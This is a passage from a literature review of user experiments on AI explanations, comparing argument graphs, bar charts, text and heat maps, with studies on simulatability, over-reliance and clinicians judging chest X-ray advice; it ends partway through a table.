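The psychological case for argument-based explanations draws on work by the computer scientist Tim Miller. In a 2019 review of research in philosophy, psychology and social science, Miller argued that explanation is a kind of conversation and that people explain by contrast. Someone who asks why a prediction was P usually wants to know why it was P rather than an alternative, Q. A good answer gives the reasons that distinguish P from Q and omits those the two share.

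Yin, Potyka and colleagues use an animal classifier to show how an explanation can depend on the alternative the reader has in mind. "Has stripes" and "eats plants" each have a strength of 0.5, and both support "zebra", which reaches 0.875 under DF-QuAD. "Horse" and "tiger" each have one supporter and one attacker of equal strength, so both stay at 0.5. The explanation for why the answer is zebra is the stripes if the alternative is a horse, and eating plants if the alternative is a tiger. A list of reasons for "zebra" would include both features in either case.

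Their second example shows that a contrast can reveal a fault that an ordinary explanation misses. They took records of people whom COMPAS had rated as low, medium or high risk for reoffending, and raised the ratings of about 70% of the African-American people in the low and medium groups by one level. They then trained a small network on the altered data and translated the network into an argument graph.

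For one African-American defendant whom the network rated as medium risk, race had the smallest influence of the eight features on the "medium" output (−0.0175). In the contrastive explanation, which covers why the rating was medium rather than low, race had the largest influence (0.2764). This is probably because the planted bias moved some people into the medium group and others out of it, so its effects on the "medium" output largely cancelled out. Across 141 cases in which changing only the person's race lowered the prediction from medium to low, the average rank of race among the eight features rose from 5.16 in the ordinary explanations to 2.62 in the contrastive ones.

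This is good evidence for contrastive content, but little evidence for or against the argument format. The researchers calculated the contrast by subtracting a feature's influence on one output from its influence on the other. Anyone could do the same with ordinary feature scores and show the result as a bar chart, as the researchers did.

### Evidence for each option instead of a recommendation

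Miller later proposed "evaluative AI", a system that presents several options with evidence for and against each and leaves the decision to the person. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, contrast this with the usual practice of making a recommendation and then explaining it. They cite studies in which people given a recommendation fixate on it and accept or dismiss it without enough thought.

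They propose argument graphs as the basis for such systems and sketch a medical example with three layers. Symptoms such as a high fever support or attack diagnoses such as viral pneumonia, which in turn support or attack treatments. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can lower its weight and see how each treatment's strength changes. The graph alone produces these strengths, so it is the model itself.

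The strengths depend on the chosen rule, however. In the example, every argument has a base score of 0.5. Under a rule called O-QuAD, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, and a bronchodilator (a drug that opens the airways) scores 0.31. Yin, Potyka and colleagues score what appears to be the same graph with the quadratic energy model and get 0.36 for antivirals, 0.24 for antibiotics and 0.15 for the bronchodilator. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the doctor sees a tie or a clear favourite. The example is only an illustration, not medical evidence, but a real system would need a reason for its rule as well as for its base scores.

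The ranking could also bring back the problem that evaluative AI was meant to solve. A busy doctor who sees antivirals at the top of a list may treat that as a recommendation, even though Yin, Miller and colleagues say that the ranking expresses the system's preferences and is not a final decision. Showing the evidence without the totals would avoid this, but the doctor would then have to weigh the evidence.

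Yin, Miller and colleagues count only a handful of attempts to build evaluative AI. One calculates how strongly each piece of evidence favours or opposes an option, and another has a language model supply the pros and cons in conversation. They say it is unclear whether existing rules keep a ranking stable when the evidence changes slightly. In the O-QuAD example, a tiny change could break the tie between antivirals and antibiotics.

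### Tests with users

Most of this research has focused on mathematical properties and tests on models. Ayoobi and colleagues, Freedman and colleagues, and Yin, Potyka and colleagues all left user studies to future work. Exceptions include a study, covered in a later section, in which epilepsy specialists rated argument templates.

*Argumentative explanations for recommendations* (Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, 2020) tested whether the way an argument is displayed affects how people rate it. Each explanation began with a claim ("We recommend this hotel") and supported it with earlier guests' opinions of features such as the rooms and the staff. One version showed the numbers of comments and the percentages of positive and negative opinions in bar charts, and the other put them in a text table. Some participants also saw how much each feature supposedly mattered to them.

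The researchers analysed responses from 150 people in the United States, whom they had recruited online and assigned to versions at random. Participants read about five hotels, chose one for an imaginary business trip, and answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5. These were the average ratings:

| Rating | Text | Bar charts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the explanation | 3.83 | 3.86 |
| Transparency | 3.80 | 3.78 |
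| Effectiveness (helps users decide well) | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| Efficiency (helps users decide faster) | 3.96 | 3.89 |
| Trust | 3.75 | 3.89 |

The display style had no significant effect on any rating. The largest difference was 0.14, for trust. If about 75 people saw each style, the margin of error for that difference is roughly 0.2, so the experiment rules out a large effect on trust but not a small one. People who were more familiar with charts did not prefer them, contrary to what the researchers had expected and what an earlier study of music recommendations had found.

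Differences between the participants mattered more. People who described themselves as attentive to other people's opinions gave higher ratings for transparency, effectiveness, efficiency and trust, whichever display they saw. They also thought more highly of explanations that included the user's preferences.

In an earlier experiment, Hernandez-Bocanegra, Ziegler and a colleague varied the content of hotel explanations. Participants rated explanations with percentages of positive and negative opinions higher in quality than summaries without percentages. The two experiments used different participants and materials, but together they suggest that people care more about which information they receive than about whether it comes as a chart or as text.

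The experiment on display style did not test the main advantage of arguments, which is that readers can contest them. The explanations contained a claim and its support but no counterarguments, and participants could not reject a reason and see the recommendation change. The preferences were also fictitious, and no hotel was the correct choice, so the ratings could not show whether either display helped anyone choose better.

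## Experiments that change the form and keep the content

In the hotel experiment, people saw the same guest opinions either as a chart or as text. Other researchers have done this with feature scores, and some also tested what people understood. When researchers assign people to the two forms at random, they can attribute a clear difference in the results to the form. Some researchers instead show everyone both forms, which requires fewer people, but someone who has just worked out a chart may find the text that follows easier.

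Keeping the content constant is harder than it sounds, and in several of the experiments below the text contained more information than the picture.

### The QCancer scores as a chart and as text

One comparison in Rago and colleagues' cancer experiment changes only the format of the explanation. Half of the participants saw occlusion scores as a bar chart, and the other half saw the same scores as lines of text. Rago and colleagues analysed responses from 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each participant judged four fictitious patients, two with a SHAP chart and two with an occlusion explanation, and rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it, on scales from 0 to 10.

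The table gives the estimated differences between versions. A positive number means the version named first did better, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Understanding, public | Understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion text against SHAP chart | +0.80* | +0.67* | +0.46* | +0.23 |
| Occlusion chart against SHAP chart | +0.04 | +0.51 | +0.39 | +0.57* |
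| Occlusion text against occlusion chart | +1.06* | −0.09 | not significant | not significant |

Only the bottom row isolates the effect of format. Members of the public felt they understood the occlusion text about one point better than the occlusion chart, while the students rated the two almost equally. Neither group trusted one more than the other. Rago and colleagues suggest that a preference for text may explain why participants favoured occlusion over SHAP. That fits the public's ratings of their understanding but not the students'. The estimate for the public is also imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 1.94), partly because no participant saw both occlusion versions.

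The ratings measured only how well people thought they understood, so Rago and colleagues added a test. After each patient, participants chose, on a new page, which of four descriptions correctly stated what the percentages meant. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. A typical member of the public had an estimated 32% chance of choosing correctly for SHAP and 24% for occlusion. A typical student had a 24% chance for SHAP and 39% for occlusion. Only the students' result for occlusion was reliably better than guessing.

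This is a poor result, because every explanation came with a note on how to interpret its percentages, and participants had seen that note on the previous page. They did much better when asked an easier question, which feature mattered most. On that question, 72% of the public and 86% of the students were right for at least three of the four patients. Most people could find the largest score, but few could recognise what it measured. Rago and colleagues accept that the test may have been too hard. They also combined the results for charts and text, so we can't tell from them whether the public understood the text better or only felt that they did.

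### Three kinds of explanation, each as bars or text

Delaunay compared feature attributions, IF-THEN rules and counterfactuals, showing each as either bars or a bulleted list. When a rule was shown as bars, each bar gave the confidence in the prediction after another condition was added. For example, one rule predicted obesity for people aged 23 to 26 who had a family history of it and did no physical activity. The first bar showed 50% confidence based on family history alone, the second showed 71% after adding age, and the third showed 90% after adding inactivity.

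The 280 participants, recruited online, were in 14 groups of 20. Half the groups estimated people's risk of obesity, and the other half estimated defendants' risk of reoffending. One group for each task received no explanation. For each of four cases, participants made their own estimate, saw the model's, ticked the features they thought the model had used, and could then revise their estimate.

Delaunay compared the features each participant ticked with those named in the explanation. Precision is the share of ticked features that the explanation had named, and recall is the share of named features that the participant ticked. If the explanation names two features and a participant ticks three, including one of those two, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2.

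The technique had a much larger effect than the format. On the obesity task, median precision was about 0.9 with rules, somewhat above 0.5 with feature attributions and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, no better than with no explanation. Using bars or text made no significant difference to precision on either task, or to how well people said they understood the model.

Format affected recall on the obesity task, but which format worked better depended on the explanation technique. People picked out more of the named features from text when the explanation was a rule or a set of attributions, and more from bars when it was a counterfactual. Testing only one technique would have hidden this difference and might have suggested that one format was better overall.

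Precision and recall measure whether people noticed the features the explanation listed, which is a limited form of understanding. They also put counterfactuals at a disadvantage, because a counterfactual may name only one or two features. A participant who correctly guesses that the model also uses age then loses precision.

The effect on trust was mixed. On the obesity task, people who had first disagreed with the model became more confident in their final estimate if they saw bars. But a trust questionnaire at the end showed no difference between the formats on either task. Delaunay also noticed that the format with better recall led fewer people to adopt the model's estimate. That format was text for rules and bars for counterfactuals. Each group had 20 people, so this pattern is more a suggestion for further research than a finding.

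### Three charts of the same SHAP scores

"Chart" also covers many designs. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared three that are common in practice, using a model that predicts house prices in Boston:

- A bar chart draws each feature's score from a shared zero line.
- A waterfall plot starts at the average prediction and places the bars end to end, so that the last one finishes at the predicted price.
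- A force plot packs the scores that raise the price against those that lower it, as if the two sides were pushing on the prediction.

The waterfall and force plots make visible that SHAP scores add up to the prediction, which a reader of the bar chart has to know already. Collaris and colleagues therefore expected them to help with questions about combined effects. In the first experiment, 267 people with at least a bachelor's degree each saw two of the three designs and answered nine questions about each one. The regression results correspond to these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant:

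| Question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this feature among the most important? | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Does it raise or lower the price? | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| What is the combined effect of two features? | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The waterfall plot's small advantages over the bar chart were not statistically significant overall, even for the combined effects it was designed to show. The force plot did worse, mainly among people who saw it first. Those who had already used another design did about as well with it, perhaps because they had learned from the earlier chart what the scores were.

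In all three designs, people found it much harder to answer questions about direction and combined effects than to identify the important features. Similarly, in the QCancer experiment, people could name the top feature but not say what its score meant.

Collaris and colleagues then redrew the two more complicated designs. The waterfall plot now ran from top to bottom, and the force plot had the price-raising features on the right, as in the other charts. In a second experiment with 279 people, the new designs brought no notable improvement. The force plot's disadvantage seemed smaller, but the evidence for this was weak. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend the bar chart because it is simpler and works equally well. The results support this for readers like the participants, but the researchers did not test text explanations.

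### Reading times and a hidden instruction

A format can only help people who read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare formats in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and found that many participants barely looked at the explanations.

Participants predicted whether students at a Portuguese university would graduate or drop out. They saw a student's grades, finances and family background and made a first choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15 students. Along with the suggestion, one group saw feature scores as red and green highlighting in the student's data table, one saw them as a bar chart and one as text. A fourth group received no explanation.

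People who saw highlighting took 1.9 times as long to make their final choice as people who saw no explanation. Those who saw bars took 3.2 times as long, and those who saw text took 4.0 times as long. Much of this difference may be the time needed to read several paragraphs. Across all groups, half of the final choices took less than 5.9 seconds. Participants made their final choice in about half the time when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed.

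Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the explanations shown to the groups with bars or text. The instruction was to choose the wrong answer, against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it.

The researchers first took this to mean that participants were not trying, but other results changed their minds. People who decided within two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds. The instruction was also in the easiest case, where every participant had already made the correct choice and the AI agreed. Spillner and colleagues conclude that people skip the details of an explanation when it supports what they already think. They also admit that they hid the instruction too well. Some people may have read and ignored it, since it asked them to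 give an answer they knew was wrong.

When the AI disagreed with people, they had more reason to read its explanation, and they switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. The odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with bars as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with text. The 95% intervals are very wide, roughly 1.2 to 21 for bars and 2 to 22 for text, so these estimates don't show that text is more persuasive than bars.

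Switching is only useful when the AI is right. Participants without AI experience who saw text switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and 73.3% where it was wrong. They followed the advice almost regardless of whether it was good, so the text mostly produced over-reliance. People with AI experience were more selective with text (51.1% when the AI was right, 36.9% when it was wrong), but with bars they followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice (59.0% and 53.0%). Spillner and colleagues did not test these smaller differences statistically.

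The comparison of formats has two weaknesses. The groups that saw highlighting or no explanation took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers chose the AI's suggestions in advance and then worked out scores to match. The groups that saw bars or text received suggestions from a real model, with SHAP scores. The fairest comparison is therefore between bars and text, but their content differed slightly. ChatGPT wrote the text from the scores and added its own reasons. In one example, it wrote that a certain unemployment rate might have helped the student find part-time work. SHAP scores contain no such reasons, and adding them could easily make the advice more convincing to a reader.

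### Adding text to a picture

Text written by a language model can also accompany a chart instead of replacing it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven pictures, including a SHAP chart, a LIME explanation and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. Each person saw all seven in two rounds, one with only the pictures and one with added explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. The order of the rounds varied between participants.

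With the added text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust in the prediction rose by 0.26, from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding rose for every picture, least for a biography with highlighted words (0.19 points) and most for the circuit board (0.53). People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. In an earlier round with 63 other people and text by GPT-4o, the gains were similar, at 0.43 points for understanding and 0.30 for trust.

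These results concern added content at least as much as format. Truss and colleagues told the model about the prediction task, the data, the explanation method and the system's accuracy before it wrote each text. The text for the circuit board explained what yellow and blue meant and where the inspector should look. It also reported that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system whatever the heat map shows. To isolate format, the researchers would have needed to give the same facts to the group with no text, for example as labels on the chart.

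The experiment also did not test comprehension. Truss and colleagues found that the rise in perceived understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. But as they point out, the text may have helped people understand the chart better or only made them feel that they did, and either would produce this result. Page times add to the doubt. The circuit-board text is about 200 words long, yet people spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance. Either the text saved them time on the chart or many of them skimmed the text.

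In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2023), Szymanski, Conati and colleagues found that people strongly preferred having both a picture and text. They studied 262 people using an app that gives advice on chronic pain. Someone who reported being frightened during a flare-up might receive a mindfulness exercise. The picture showed which themes in the person's answers had led to that advice, and the text explained that negative emotions can make pain feel worse. Each participant first saw one of these and then a hybrid of the two.

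People strongly preferred the hybrid, but they rated it higher only on usefulness, not on trust or the other measures. The picture and the text contained different information, so the hybrid offered more content than either one alone. Participants also always saw the hybrid second, after they had already used the app once. Szymanski and colleagues found that adding text to the picture helped more than adding the picture to the text, which makes sense if only the text explained why the advice should work.

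### Whether people prefer pictures, and which people

In *Visual or Textual*, Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) took more care to match the content. Their system recommends videos and articles based on concepts that learners have marked as difficult. One version used coloured bands, a word cloud and bar charts to show the percentage match between a video and each concept. The other gave the same percentages in template sentences. All 54 participants tried both.

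Participants trusted the pictures more than the text (5.64 against 5.28 on a seven-point scale) and were more satisfied with them (4.21 against 4.01 on a five-point scale). Ratings for transparency and feeling in control did not differ significantly. Of the 54 participants, 46 preferred the pictures, often because they were quicker to take in. A few preferred the text because it seemed more complete or less open to interpretation.

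This preference may partly reflect convenience, because the coloured bands were visible at once, whereas readers of the text had to press a button to see the same percentages. Ul Ain and colleagues also describe the extra trust as "appropriate", meaning that people relied on good recommendations and recognised bad ones. Their questionnaire can't establish that, because it did not test how people responded to bad recommendations.

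These results are compatible with the hotel experiment, which found no significant difference in trust but was too imprecise to rule out an advantage of this size for charts. The 0.36-point difference on a seven-point scale is equivalent to about 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The public's preference for text in the QCancer experiment is harder to reconcile with these results, although it concerned understanding instead of trust, and the pictures differed too. A coloured band showing how well a video matches a topic needs much less explanation than a bar showing how far a cancer risk would fall without one symptom.

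Personality made some difference in the recommender experiment. Conscientious people gained more trust and satisfaction from the pictures, agreeable people felt more in control with them, and people who decide by intuition trusted both formats about equally. Ul Ain and colleagues compared ten traits across four ratings, so they had about 40 chances to find an effect. They report that the results held after they corrected for this, but 54 people is a small sample for such detailed comparisons.

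Familiarity with charts and technical expertise had no effect on which format people in the recommender experiment rated higher. Collaris and colleagues, with ten times as many participants, also found that people who reported better visual skills did not do better with the more complicated charts. For now, there is little basis for choosing someone's format by asking how good they are with charts, though a proper test of chart reading might give a different answer than these self-reports.

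### Felt and measured understanding

Most of these experiments rely on what people said about their own understanding, but Delaunay found no correlation between people's ratings of their understanding and their precision or recall in identifying the features. In the measures of trust, however, people who reported a larger rise in confidence also adopted the model's answer more often, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.49 on the two tasks. Self-reports may therefore predict whether people will follow a model better than they predict whether people understand it.

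In an experiment published in 2021, Szymanski and others compared visual and textual explanations for readers with different levels of expertise. According to Rago and colleagues, lay readers preferred the visual explanations but misinterpreted them more often than the textual ones. A designer who asked lay readers only which format they preferred would have chosen the one they misinterpreted more often.

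Collaris and colleagues found better agreement between ratings and correct answers. People who rated a chart as more informative also answered more questions correctly, and the force plot did worse on both measures. One likely reason is that participants rated each chart after answering nine questions about it, so they had already discovered how hard it was to use. Delaunay's participants only ticked features, which would not have shown them what they had failed to understand.

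Across all 546 participants in the chart experiments, those who reported more knowledge of AI found the charts more informative but got slightly fewer answers right. The effect was small, but it is a reason not to let people who work with AI judge which charts are clear by their own impression.

When asked what was good and bad about the explanation, some participants in Delaunay's no-explanation groups answered without seeming to notice that they had not received one. Delaunay suggests that harder tasks would measure understanding better, such as asking people to use an explanation to predict what the model would do with a different case.

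## Experiments that ask people to predict the model

In a simulatability test, people predict what the model will do with a case other than the one explained. To do this, they have to learn something about how the model behaves, whereas Delaunay's participants could tick the features that an explanation named just by reading it.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used both main forms of this experiment. In forward simulation, people study some of the model's predictions and then predict its output for new cases. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case with the model's output and predict the output after some details of the case change. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a variant in which people change one feature themselves to get a different output.

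In the two-symptom model, a risk above 10% counts as high. Someone who has learned only that A matters slightly more than B may wrongly predict "high" for a patient with A alone, while someone who has learned that the risk is high only when both symptoms are present will be right about every patient.

### What the test has to rule out

An explanation can reveal the model output that people are asked to predict. LIME's display, for instance, may include the predicted probability, which people could copy. In their forward test, Hase and Bansal therefore showed people explanations for one set of cases and tested them on another set without explanations.

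People may also answer the task itself instead of thinking about the model. Anyone who can recognise a wolf will usually predict the output of a good wolf classifier. To prevent this, researchers can select cases so that the model is wrong half the time. They also need a comparison group that sees the same predictions without explanations, because people can learn something about the model from examples alone. Participants have to answer every question, because if they could skip the hard ones, an explanation that covers only a few cases would seem better than it is.

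A colourful picture might help people just by holding their attention. To check for this, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, showed one group heat maps that marked visually striking parts of each image but did not depend on the classifier.

### Heat maps in three tasks

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people online and analysed the 723 who passed their checks. Each person did one task and saw one kind of heat map or none. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new images without heat maps. The tasks were:

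- **Huskies and wolves:** the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves:** the classifier separated two plant families that people could not tell apart by leaf shape, so details such as veins and edges mattered.
- **Foxes:** a general image classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

The table shows the average share of correct predictions across the three rounds for three of the six methods tested. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no heat map. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of an image.

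| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Uninformative | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82%* | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74%* | 85%* | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85%* | 60% |

The uninformative maps didn't clearly help in any task, so attention alone probably doesn't explain the gains. Grad-CAM did best with the wolves, perhaps because its coarse highlighting is enough to show a snowy background. The finer gradient maps did slightly better on leaves.

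None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect the cause is the limitation described earlier, that a heat map shows where to look but not what matters there. Consistent with this, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But this pattern comes from only three tasks, and the fox task differed in other ways. In particular, a classifier's mistakes may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 images.

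Colin and colleagues also scored each method's faithfulness with a deletion test. The more faithful methods were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. The methods also differed in appearance and level of detail, so this result doesn't mean faithfulness is irrelevant.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the accuracy of the explanations. They showed 200 people jagged curves and asked which of two classes an AI would choose. The choices actually followed a rule the researchers had written, in which a peak in one short stretch of the curve meant class A and a dip meant class B. A heat map marked the stretch but not the class, so it could stay visible during the test without revealing the answer.

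When the heat map's highlighting was all in the right place, people predicted 69% of the outputs correctly. When 85% of it was in the right place, they predicted 62.5% correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. At 70% and 55%, they were close to guessing (54% and 52.5%). Large errors in a heat map therefore harm understanding, but many people were close to guessing even with a perfect map.

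### Weights, rules and similar cases

Hase and Bansal tested other kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students saw LIME's weights, Anchors' rules and three less familiar explanations. A prototype explanation shows the stored example most similar to the case. A decision-boundary explanation edits the case step by step until the prediction flips. A composite explanation combines the other four.

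Before seeing the explanations, students' predictions were correct about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for income. The table gives the change in accuracy after they saw the explanations, in percentage points, with asterisks for significant results. The left pair of columns and the right pair divide the same 2,166 responses in different ways.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income | New cases | Altered cases |
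|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 results are significant, and about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation worked. The margins of error are also wide, roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment can't rule out useful gains from most of the methods. Colin and colleagues criticise designs in which everyone answers first without explanations and then with them, because practice may improve the second score.

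It makes sense that LIME helped with income data but not with reviews. A weight for education also applies to the next person, but a weight for "bittersweet" doesn't help with a review that lacks the word. In one test question, for example, the model had rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and students had to predict its output after several words changed, with "teary" replacing "bittersweet". Under the Anchors rule, "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating, but the rule didn't cover reviews without the word. LIME gave tiny weights to all the words it listed, including the ones that changed. The model's output changed to negative, which only 7 of 13 responses across all the methods predicted.

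Students' ratings of the explanations were poor predictors of which ones helped them. They gave the composite some of the highest ratings, although it brought no clear improvement. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points.

### A model with visible workings

If people can read the model itself, they don't need a separate explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what people gain from seeing the model in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight features, and participants saw either the formula or only its output. The two-feature and eight-feature formulas gave the same rounded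 predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. As expected, those who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, which is easy to remember.

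However, they did not follow the model's advice more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following it would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants. A later experiment measured the use of advice more directly:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

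Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of 0.5. The two groups also did not differ significantly on this measure.

The researchers then tested whether people would notice a serious mistake. The formula gives bathrooms so much weight that it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with lower prices.

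Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among those participants, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a warning could make anyone more sceptical of the model. The difference was also absent in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model.

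These results complicate Rudin's case for readable models. A readable formula did not help these participants catch its mistakes, but it helped the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom test after seeing how heavily the formula weighted bathrooms. A developer with time to look for faults may benefit from a display that distracts someone making a quick decision.

### Written and interactive explanations

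More recent experiments test explanations that language models write about their own answers. Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions. With the model's explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers in 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. At other times, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct guess. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

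Two percentage points is far less than the 15 to 31 points that language-model judges gained in the same study. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) mentions that experiments with people are hard to scale, which is why such judges are popular. But Hong and Roth's judge made the same prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time, so a large gain for a judge is weak evidence that people would benefit.

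Interactive explanations let people ask for more, for example by choosing which features may change in a counterfactual. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, note that interactive versions in earlier experiments often gave people more information as well as more control. They therefore let all 64 student participants generate as many counterfactuals as they liked. One group adjusted the settings with sliders, another received random settings, and a third had fixed settings.

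After 30 minutes, participants identified the features that mattered, predicted outputs for new cases and chose changes that would reverse an output. The three groups scored almost the same, between 7.4 and 7.7 out of 10. The group with sliders explored more than the group with fixed settings, but reported more frustration and rated its own understanding lower (3.05 against 4.27 on a seven-point scale). The groups were small and the task was fairly easy, so control might still help with a more complicated model. In a 2019 experiment by Cheng and others, people with sliders showed better understanding but took longer.

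Neither experiment suggests that fluent text or interaction solves the problems Hase and Bansal found. Hong and Roth's result also shows a risk of overconfidence, since people became much more confident while their predictions hardly improved.

### When predicting the model is the wrong goal

People can predict a model well without knowing why it gives its answers. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 23 of the 51 people with perfect heat maps predicted at least 16 of 20 outputs correctly. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of the 23 named the peaks and dips. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some may have recognised the pattern without being able to describe it. Even so, an auditor could not use a good prediction score as proof of whether a model relies on a forbidden feature.

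People can also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people to judge statements about four kinds of explanation. Some statements followed from the explanation, while others went beyond what it covered. For example, a counterfactual shows which change would reverse a decision, but not which feature is most important overall. People understood feature-importance scores and pictures of the model's decision regions best, but they also read too much into these most often, and were overconfident when they did. A prediction test would reveal such a mistake only if one of its cases depended on the mistaken conclusion.

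Baer and colleagues argue that if an explanation can't help people predict a model in a simple experiment, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. That seems too strong for a doctor, who already has the model's output and has to decide whether to accept it for one patient. If a heat map for suspected pneumonia highlights only the letter "L" at the edge of the X-ray, the doctor can see that this isn't evidence of disease, even without being able to predict the model's output for the next patient. Conversely, in the apartment experiments, seeing the two-feature formula made people better at predicting the model but worse at correcting its largest mistake.

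## Experiments with clinicians making diagnoses

Researchers test whether explanations help clinicians decide when to accept a model's answer by comparing the clinicians' final diagnoses with a reference diagnosis, often one that specialists have agreed on. A useful explanation would lead clinicians to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But an explanation that only made them accept more answers would also raise their accuracy if the model was usually right.

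### Heat maps and text for chest X-rays

For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students, mostly from the United Kingdom and Romania. All had some training in reading chest X-rays, but none was a fully qualified radiologist. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, advice with a heat map, advice with a text explanation, and advice with both. For each X-ray, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers selected cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right, as judged by three experienced radiologists.

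The study led participants to believe that they were using a different AI model in each condition, so that their opinion of one would not affect their opinion of the next, but the same image network made all the suggestions. Grad-CAM produced the heat maps, and a language model attached to the network wrote the text. The language model had been trained on sentences from real radiology reports, and it received the network's answer before writing reasons for it. The conditions differed in content as well as format, because the text could mention a sign's size, its severity and how certain the finding was, whereas the heat map could only mark a location.

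Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text than with text and heat map together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with the heat map alone. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This extra agreement lowered accuracy when the advice was wrong but raised it when the advice was right, so the effects cancelled out overall. That result depends on the AI's accuracy, which the researchers set at 70%. With a less accurate AI, text would probably have led to lower overall accuracy than the other conditions.

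Participants nevertheless liked text best:

| Condition | Average rank (1 is best) | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Text and heat map | 2.05 | 43.1 |
| Advice alone | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 39.6 |

They also estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate.

The 7.3-point and 6.2-point differences were no longer significant at the usual 5% threshold after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, so they need replication.

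### Good explanations of wrong advice

The three radiologists also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. This is different from faithfulness, because they were judging what the explanation showed about the X-ray, not what it showed about the network. For a wrong suggestion, they rated how well the explanation picked out signs that would be relevant to it. Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gave four combinations:

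| | Worse explanation | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
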